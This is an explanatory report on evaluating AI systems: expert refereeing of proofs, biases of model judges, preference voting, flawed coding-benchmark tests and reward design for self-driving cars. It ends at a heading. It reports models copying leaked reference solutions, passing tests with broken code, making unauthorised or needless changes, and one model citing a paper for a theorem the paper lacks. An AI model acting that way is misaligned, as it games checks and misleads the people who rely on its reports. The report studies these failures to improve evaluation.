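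Each solution got at least two referees and one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) treats a mathematical gap as a minor revision if the referee did not need to see the correction and was confident that a competent specialist could make it. Otherwise the revision was major. A correct and comprehensible proof could not rank below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

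Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best system got "six or seven" of the ten problems right, and attributed the uncertainty to answers near the edge of "minor revisions". The published verdicts suggest that the uncertainty is mainly about whether to credit a solution the system never produced. The system, ProofCouncil, was built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University around OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It passed six problems (1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9) but produced nothing on problem 6, because errors in OpenAI's service outlasted its time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, running alone, received a verdict of essentially flawless on that problem, and the editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have done the same. When First Proof (2026) announced its next results in October, it described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more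 than before, which implies an earlier count of seven.

Howlett is right that the threshold matters, however, and it matters by much more than one problem. Counting the editors' verdicts at three possible pass marks gives these totals out of ten:

| System | Essentially flawless only | Also minor revisions (the actual pass mark) | Also major revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 6 | 7 |
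| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ProofCouncil loses its lead over the model inside it at the strictest mark. Many of the minor revisions concerned missing citations, so that mark is a harsh measure of mathematical ability, though a journal editor might prefer it. Three systems solved problem 2 by closely following a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof.

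Even the experts' own solutions weren't always complete. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The experts who contributed it had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that settling the whole range would be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has stood for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed with a reply that no answer key could have graded, proving the inequality for other values, including one family that the referees thought new.

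Expert judgement takes a lot of time. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to produce, about $12 each. The referees met for two days, or roughly one and a half expert-days per solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated proof is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

First Proof changed its scoring for the third round in October. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A blank scored zero and a wrong proof could score less, so the scale also reflected the time referees waste on wrong proofs. Siege, an Anthropic system, left five problems blank and got three right. GPT-6 Astra got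 seven right, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

ProofCouncil's rise to nine is probably real progress, but its size is uncertain, partly because the earlier count was either six or seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring rules changed.

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can avoid much of the refereeing by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This avoids errors that a referee might miss when tired or when a claim sounds standard. Barring a bug, the kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. The author has more work to do, however, because Lean rejects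 even a correct proof until every step is in code.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the original problem said. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. One way to write this is that, however large a number n you choose, there is a p beyond it such that p and p + 2 are both prime:

for every n there is a p with: p > n and p is prime and p + 2 is prime

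A careless author might write "if" instead of "and":

for every n there is a p with: if p > n, then p is prime and p + 2 is prime

The second statement is trivially true because we can choose p = 0, which is never greater than n. The condition is then false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept a valid proof of a line or two, but it wouldn't prove the intended claim.

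Two of the failed solutions in First Proof's second round show what a proof checker such as Lean would and wouldn't have caught. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed that theorem to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it. Lean would have caught this, because an author has to prove a theorem or declare it as an assumption before using it. On problem 10, Momus made up a wrong definition of the central concept. Lean would have accepted the proof despite this if the rest of the argument had been valid.

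This division of labour matters more now that AI systems produce proofs in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this is much less work than refereeing the proofs, since a reader needs to check only the statement and the definitions it depends on. But Lean can't do it, and it takes somebody who knows the field.

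### Models as judges

Most tasks have no formal statement to prove. Judging an essay or a summary requires reading it, and a language model can read thousands in the time a person reads one. The model usually either grades a single answer or picks the better of two.

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears. To measure this, an evaluator shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from that year and found that position bias had almost disappeared. Where it remains, averaging over both orders cancels it. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, each answer wins 60% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second, which averages to 50%.

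Length bias is harder to correct than position bias, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) defines length bias as giving a longer answer a higher score even when the extra text adds no substance. All five judges from 2026 still had this bias, and they also responded to the emotional tone of an answer and to appeals to authority. To measure length bias, an evaluator can pad some answers without adding content and count how often the verdict flips.

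A designer might hope to average out such biases with a panel of judges. For tone, however, the choice of question explained 90% of the variation in flipped verdicts. Some rewrites fooled almost every judge and others almost none. The benefit of a panel depends on how far its members' errors correlate. If n judges have errors with correlation ρ between each pair, the panel reduces noise only as much as this number of independent judges would:

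n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

Two model judges can often agree and still both be wrong. Gehrmann asked several models whether summaries were faithful to their articles and compared the verdicts with human labels. The models matched the labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges that accurate, with independent errors, would agree on about 60% of the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%, so they must have given the same wrong verdict on at least a fifth of them. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong are surely defensible. But the labels weren't just noise, because a smaller model trained on them matched them better than any of the prompted models did.

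Self-preference means a judge favours text from itself or its own model family. It is difficult to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rate its own text highest simply because that text is best. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) controlled for this by having three judges from different providers grade the same short answers, and counting a judge as lenient when it passed an answer that the other two failed. None was meaningfully more lenient towards its own provider's models. Pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 98.7% of the answers.

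This reassuring result may not carry over to essays, because short factual answers leave little room for favouritism. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did find that models favoured their own family when grading with rubrics. It also found that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other families. To separate bias from quality, an evaluator can use tasks with checkable answers and count how often a judge prefers a wrong answer from its own family to a right one from another family.

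Model judges also grade difficult work too generously. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human graders on university-level proofs. Four judges inflated scores by an average of up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36, with Llama 4 Maverick the most lenient. Human graders gave the best model's proofs 0.91 on the same scale. First Proof's referees noticed that AI-written proofs tend to cover routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest one. A judge that rewards detail and confident references would probably pass many such proofs.

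### Turning votes into a number

For many requests there is no correct answer, and developers ask people which of two replies they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such votes into one score per reply. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If 75 of 100 voters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C by the same margin, the gaps add and the odds multiply, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

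Public leaderboards for chatbots use this model to rank systems from visitors' votes. Developers use it to train reward models. For each vote the reward model scores the winning and the losing reply, and training reduces

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model gives both replies the same score, and 0.29 if it scores the winner 1.1 higher. Over thousands of votes, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of reply that tend to win.

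The formula treats all voters as one slightly inconsistent person with a single scale of quality. It can give the same result when some voters would always choose A and others would always choose B as when everybody is nearly indifferent.

### When groups of voters disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's votes but is invisible to the reward model. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These customers have little use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so they vote for replies that don't mention it. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which barely helps the majority and badly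 hurts the students who need it.

Suppose 70 of 100 voters are well-off and 30 are poor. They compare three replies about paying for college, and each group values each reply on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Value to the 70 | Value to the 30 | Average value | Average share of votes won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarships | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 85% | 1.82 |
| Student loans | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 35% | 0.16 |
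| Pell Grant | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 30% | 0 |

Everybody prefers scholarships to loans, so scholarships win that comparison 100 to 0. Scholarships and loans each beat the grant 70 to 30, so the grant comes last even though it has the highest average value. This happens because a vote records which reply somebody prefers, but not by how much. The 30 poor voters each gain 8 points from the grant over scholarships, while the other 70 each lose 2.

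Ranking replies by their average share of votes won is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such mixed votes ranks the replies as the Borda count does when every pair of replies is compared equally often. A company that trains a reward model this way has adopted a voting rule, probably without discussing the choice.

Adding a reply to a Borda count can also change the order of the existing replies, even if no voter changes their mind about them. The example could include a fourth reply, a clumsier version of the Pell Grant one, that every group ranks just below the original. The grant would then win 30%, 30% and 100% of the votes in its three comparisons, an average of 53%. Loans would win 0%, 70% and 70%, an average of 47%, so the grant would overtake them. Whoever chooses which replies to compare therefore influences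 the ranking.

Economists have a serious objection to the "average value" column. It assumes that a 10 from a poor student and a 4 from a rich one are on the same scale, and no vote or survey can prove that. Someone who rejects such comparisons can still object on moral grounds to the Borda count's result here, for instance because it lets a mild majority preference outweigh an urgent need.

Some of the remedies are technical. The fitted scores in the table predict that scholarships beat loans 84% of the time and beat the grant 86% of the time, but the actual figures are 100% and 70%. Misfits like these are a sign that voters fall into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.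 A chatbot that gave more weight to the low end of the range was harder to trick into harmful answers. In the college example, a simpler remedy is for the chatbot to ask about the student's family income, so the context is no longer hidden.

### Who is entitled to decide

Experts are best placed to judge correctness when only they can see the mistake. On problem 5 of First Proof's second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole proof depended on the difference. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. Non-experts voting on the proof would probably have accepted it, and might even have praised it for looking thorough.

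But experts disagree too. Software maintainers, for example, disagree about whether the same patch is good enough to accept. Whoever picks the experts also has some influence over the verdict. First Proof asked the people who set each problem to suggest its referees, which is sensible in a narrow field but tends to select people who share the setter's taste. More importantly, knowing the facts doesn't entitle experts to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. A cancer specialist can say how likely a treatment is to add six months to a patient's life, but the patient should decide whether six months is worth the nausea.

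The main argument for letting affected users decide is that they live with the result and know things about their own lives that no outside evaluator does, such as whether they can pay for college. But people often vote for replies that are long, confident or flattering, and may regret it later. The people affected are also often not the users. Courts use risk tools to assess defendants, for example, so if only users vote, defendants have no say and the tool's score will reflect what judges find convenient.

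Developers can argue that they are legally and publicly accountable for what their systems do. They also need rules that are consistent across users. Even if most users wanted instructions for making a poison, that would be no reason to reward a model for supplying them. Gehrmann points out that a reward model has to cover refusals of such requests as well as quality, which ties its scores to the policies of the organisation that built it. But the developers' financial interest weakens their case. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to reward whatever keeps people subscribed, and outsiders can rarely inspect its reward model.

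Developers can't hand over the decision completely. Somebody has to recruit the voters, choose which replies they compare and pick the rule that combines their votes. The college example shows that each of these choices can change the winner. It's reasonable to expect developers to publish them.

The three claims conflict less if each authority decides only what it is best placed to judge. For a medical chatbot, doctors should settle whether a stated dose is correct, as they already do when they write the rubrics for some medical benchmarks. Patients should decide how blunt the chatbot is, and the developer can decide which requests to refuse. Some questions still need more than one authority. When somebody reports chest pain, a doctor can estimate the chance of a heart attack, and the patient can weigh that risk against a needless trip to hospital. But needless trips also crowd the emergency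 room, which harms other patients who never talked to the chatbot.

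## Checking what a test accepts, rejects and ignores

Somebody has to choose what a software test runs and what result it expects. The test then compares the actual result with the expected one without further judgment, which makes it look more objective than an expert referee or a language model acting as judge. In many coding benchmarks, a programmer made those choices to check one particular change, without knowing that the test would later be used to grade AI systems. Such tests can reject working code and accept broken code, and they ignore much of what makes code worth using.

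### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is probably the best-known benchmark for AI coding. Its builders collected resolved issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the patch, or set of code changes, a programmer wrote to resolve each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. Tests in the second pass on both, so a failure there means the model's patch has broken something else. The patch must pass every test in both sets to count as correct, and there is no partial credit.

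In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown.

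### Tests that reject working code

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

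| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that insist on one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of behaviour that the task description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had filed an issue complaining that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a variable declared as text. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the new test file begins by importing that function by name.

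Suppose a model solves the problem with a function called read_type_hint. The patch may produce correct diagrams, but Python raises an import error when it loads the test file, so the patch fails before any test in the file checks a diagram.

A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the other common flaw. The human patch resolved three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

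A model that saw the human patch during training can still pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

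Strict tests and leaked solutions distort scores more in combination. A model that has memorized the fix has far fewer correct fixes rejected than one that has to work it out, so error rates differ between systems and even the ranking becomes unreliable. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass them without leaked information, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. A lucky guess could probably pass some of the 82, but further gains would still have been hard to interpret.

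### The replacement had similar flaws

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task by running the tests and reading failed attempts, then a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both figures leave out any broken tasks among them.

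As before, the flaws included strict tests and unstated requirements, but some descriptions also pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the description called for one space and the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were too weak and could pass incomplete work. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

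OpenAI had a motive for finding fault with SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, its coding agent Codex had scored only 31 points on the benchmark in tests by Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on others. But Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark and so had the opposite motive, reached much the same conclusion with Reflection AI in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. More than half of those 480 tasks had defects in the grading software or its environment, such as a test run so broad that it ran out of memory. Excluding these and 21 miscellaneous cases leaves 212 of the 731 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%.

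One repaired task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder. Agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". No agent had solved the task before its description included an instruction to remove ".app". With that instruction, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it.

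Copied solutions were a problem here too. During the repair work, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of those tasks.

### Tests that accept incomplete code

The February audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly false rejects. Finding false accepts requires looking at solutions that passed. One discarded SWE-Bench Pro task required a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything and always reported finding nothing would have passed.

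*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such cases automatically. A language model reads a passing solution, splits the task description into separate requirements and writes a new test for any requirement the solution seems to break. The researchers keep the test only if the reference solution passes it and a second model confirms that the description requires the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing solutions on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one such test. In one case, a compressed file had to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the file, which made it smaller but unreadable, and it passed because the official test compared only the sizes.

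The share of faulty passes was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE because models were copying solutions. DeepSWE's builders had written its tests from scratch to avoid weak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the solutions for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, while those for DeepSWE came from several models, so DeepSWE's tests aren't necessarily the weakest. But new tests by careful authors evidently miss many faults.

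These figures depend on what counts as a requirement. Yao and colleagues tried another method that saves work by reusing each new test on every solution to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 solutions, compared with 1,265 for the full method, and only about half of its rejections matched the full method's. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, so 34.4% is best read as a moderately accurate estimate.

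False accepts and false rejects can also cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 51.4% of the time on SWE-Bench Pro. Removing the faulty passes lowers this to 36.4%, while crediting correct solutions that strict tests rejected would raise it again. The score might end up near 51.4%, but with a different set of tasks counted as passed.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Maintainers of an open-source project may reject code that fully resolves an issue, because somebody will have to read, extend and fix it for years. In its 2025 experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR sorted the faults in 15 submissions into five kinds. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, and only one of those four failed to do its main job. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and two had other weaknesses, such as being hard to read.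 Submissions that failed the tests had these secondary faults about as often, so passing was some evidence that the code worked but little evidence that it was good in other ways. Four submissions is a very small sample, however, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they decided whether they would merge it into the project.

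Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every merge rate by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of issues gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke other parts of the project or didn't resolve the issue.

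The gap looks larger when METR converts it into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. Both figures are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

METR doesn't claim that the study establishes a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The review also wasn't fully realistic, because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three projects and one harness, and newer models may do better. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than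 test scores, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. They turned down a third of the human patches, and they also merge patches that don't work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. A reviewer can spot untidy code by reading it but has to measure how fast it runs. Fourteen of the 30 patches also changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered.

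### One in 27 against six in ten

In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding of flaws in 59.4% of its tasks.

How the samples were chosen explains much of this. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and broken tests are one of the main causes of such failures. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and the share is higher if any of the 362 tasks outside the audit are also flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

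OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a valid solution. METR asked whether the particular patch that failed was good enough to merge, and a patch that fails a broken test can still be bad. A rough calculation narrows the gap between their results. The models in METR's study failed between a third and two thirds of the issues. If 16% of the issues have broken tests and the models failed all of those, then a quarter to a half of their failures involve broken tests, or about 7 to 13 of the 27 issues. But maintainers would merge only a third to a half of the AI patches that passed. If they accepted the same share of the patches that failed broken tests, they would find a valid patch on between two and six issues. METR found one, which is low but possible in such a small sample.

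If OpenAI's 16% is right, METR's main gap is somewhat too wide, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If maintainers would merge half of the patches on that 16% of tasks, the merge rate would rise by 8 points, or 12 after the adjustment. The gap would then shrink from 24 points to 12, but would not close.

### Security, reasoning, side effects and the need to act

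Other benchmarks leave out other properties. In recent studies, researchers have measured four of them separately from task success.

Tests that check only whether code works can miss security flaws. For example, a program that imports documents can handle ordinary archives correctly and still let a specially crafted one write files outside its folder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the code should do, without mentioning security. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. Code that does nothing passes every security test, so Wu and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the code also worked.

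These tasks come from places where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, so ordinary code is probably insecure much less often. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between working code and secure code on a set of short functions. Across the newest flagship models of seven families, 13% to 28% of the code worked but was insecure. Every family had narrowed the gap on at least one measure over three generations, but none had closed it.

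Mathematics tests often check the final answer but not the reasoning behind it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who simplified a function incorrectly but still found the right minimum, −1/2, because the incorrect function happened to have the same minimum. Models seem to have a similar problem. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two competitions that check only final answers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). When *ComBench* (2026) graded its full proofs on olympiad combinatorics problems, 43.5% fell short of full marks. Across all the models tested, the most common fault was a missing central idea. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and combinatorics may simply be harder. An earlier study cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that answers were correct about 16 percentage points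 more often than the reasoning behind them.

An agent can also do something nobody authorised while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same incident. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as unauthorised. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change.

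That figure includes ambiguous requests where the right response was to ask a question. Those tasks have no goal to reach, so every run on them counts as successful. On the clear requests, the share was 4.1%. Models with similar success rates could still differ widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of all runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

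Finally, almost every coding benchmark is built from tasks where the code needs changing, but real projects also receive many reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human patch and then gave agents the original issue. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. The agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Many of those changes would pass SWE-bench's own tests, which check only that the code still works.

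Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to stop if there was nothing to fix, raised the rate at which it left working code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. But on issues that an earlier patch had fixed only partly or wrongly, the same instruction raised the rate at which it wrongly left the code alone from 77.3% to 93.6%. A benchmark containing only fully fixed issues would have shown only the improvement.

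### How to list what a test ignores

To find out what a set of tests ignores, a reader can split the task description into separate requirements and write next to each one the test that would fail if the code broke it. The tests ignore any requirement that has no such test. The next step is mutation testing, which means damaging a correct solution on purpose, for example by deleting a line or returning a fixed value, and running the tests again. If they still pass, they don't check the part that was damaged.

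A description leaves out whatever its author took for granted, so the list also needs the expectations of people who will use, maintain or attack the software. METR's five kinds of fault are a reasonable starting point for maintainers' expectations. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harm by coding agents, offers a usable rule for side effects. It treats an outcome as outside the request if nobody explicitly asked for it, a careful agent could have done the job without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it comes from misreading or overextending the instructions. For example, making a script executable may be part of the job, but letting every user of the machine edit it generally isn't.

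Suppose a company asks for a button that lets customers download all their invoices in one file. The only test logs in as a customer with three invoices, presses the button and checks that the file contains three documents. The list might then look like this:

| Question | Code that passes the test anyway | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirements have no test? | Crashes for customers without invoices | The same test with no invoices |
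| How could somebody misuse it? | Sends anyone's invoices to whoever changes the customer number in the link | A request for another customer's file, which the program should refuse |
| What else could it change? | Empties a shared folder to clean up after itself | A comparison of the folder before and after |
| Does it work at full scale? | Takes ten minutes for 5,000 invoices | A time limit on a large account |
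| Who has to maintain it? | Copies 400 lines from elsewhere in the program | A maintainer's review |
| Was the change needed? | Adds a second button beside an existing one | Some tasks where the feature already exists |

The company can then decide which checks are worth doing. Checking for misuse takes little effort and could prevent a serious leak of private data, while a maintainer's review may be unnecessary for a tool that the company will use for a week. The company should list anything it leaves unchecked in a note next to the score.

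A list made in advance will still be incomplete. When Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests using only the task descriptions, existing tests and reference solutions, they caught just 13.4% of the faulty passes that their full method found. When they also inspected a few randomly chosen submissions per task and reused the resulting tests, they caught 72.4%. Whoever makes the list should therefore read some of the solutions that passed.

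## Combining measurements into one number

A company that tests its invoice button for correctness, security and speed may want to combine the results into a single number to choose between two versions. The usual method is to multiply each result by a weight and add them up. The weights determine how much of a gain in one result makes up for a loss in another. If a self-driving car loses 100 points for a crash and gains 10 for an arrival, ten arrivals make up for one crash, even if nobody would have agreed to that trade when asked.

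A plain average is also a choice of weights, because it treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another. Suppose a group of models score between 40 and 90 on a coding test and between 70 and 74 on a safety test. Ranking them by their average score orders them almost entirely by coding, even though the two tests have equal weight.

### The price of a crash

Take a driving reward of +10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. If c is the chance of crashing on a trip, driving earns on average

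10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c

This is positive when c is below 1/11. On 10 km trips, the reward therefore favours driving over parking unless the car crashes more often than once per 110 km (105 km if the crash happens halfway through a trip). To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 points to about a million.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely, and could calculate totals for nine. For each reward they compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway, a car that stays parked, and a successful trip.

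| What the car had to do | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Break-even, km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |
| Cross an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Use a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Drive in a city (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| Drive in a city (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Drive in a city, planning each manoeuvre | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 | None |
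| Drive in a city, following a set path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | None |
| Drive on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None |
| Race in a video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | None |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the first crash, but its break-even figure follows from −2,342, which is also what the reward's formula gives.)

Seven of the nine rewards have no break-even point, because a car that crashes halfway scores more than one that stays parked. The CARLA reward, for example, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets. Drifting fully into the other lane loses another two points, equal to two metres of progress. A crash also ends the trip, but the car keeps the points for the distance it has covered, while a parked car gets no points for progress.

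For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. The estimate is roughly 2,000 km for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, assuming that drinking multiplies the risk by 37. Sober drivers of that age travel about 75,000 km per collision, and drivers aged 50 to 60, the safest group, travel farther. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

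These calculations rest on assumed speeds and trip lengths, often 1 km, and road-safety standards are not a reasonable requirement for a racing game. But a different assumed trip length would not explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

One practical argument for the low penalties is that a car crashes often while it is learning, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training with a car that already drives better, or raise the penalty in stages to a realistic level.

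### Eight checks for a reward

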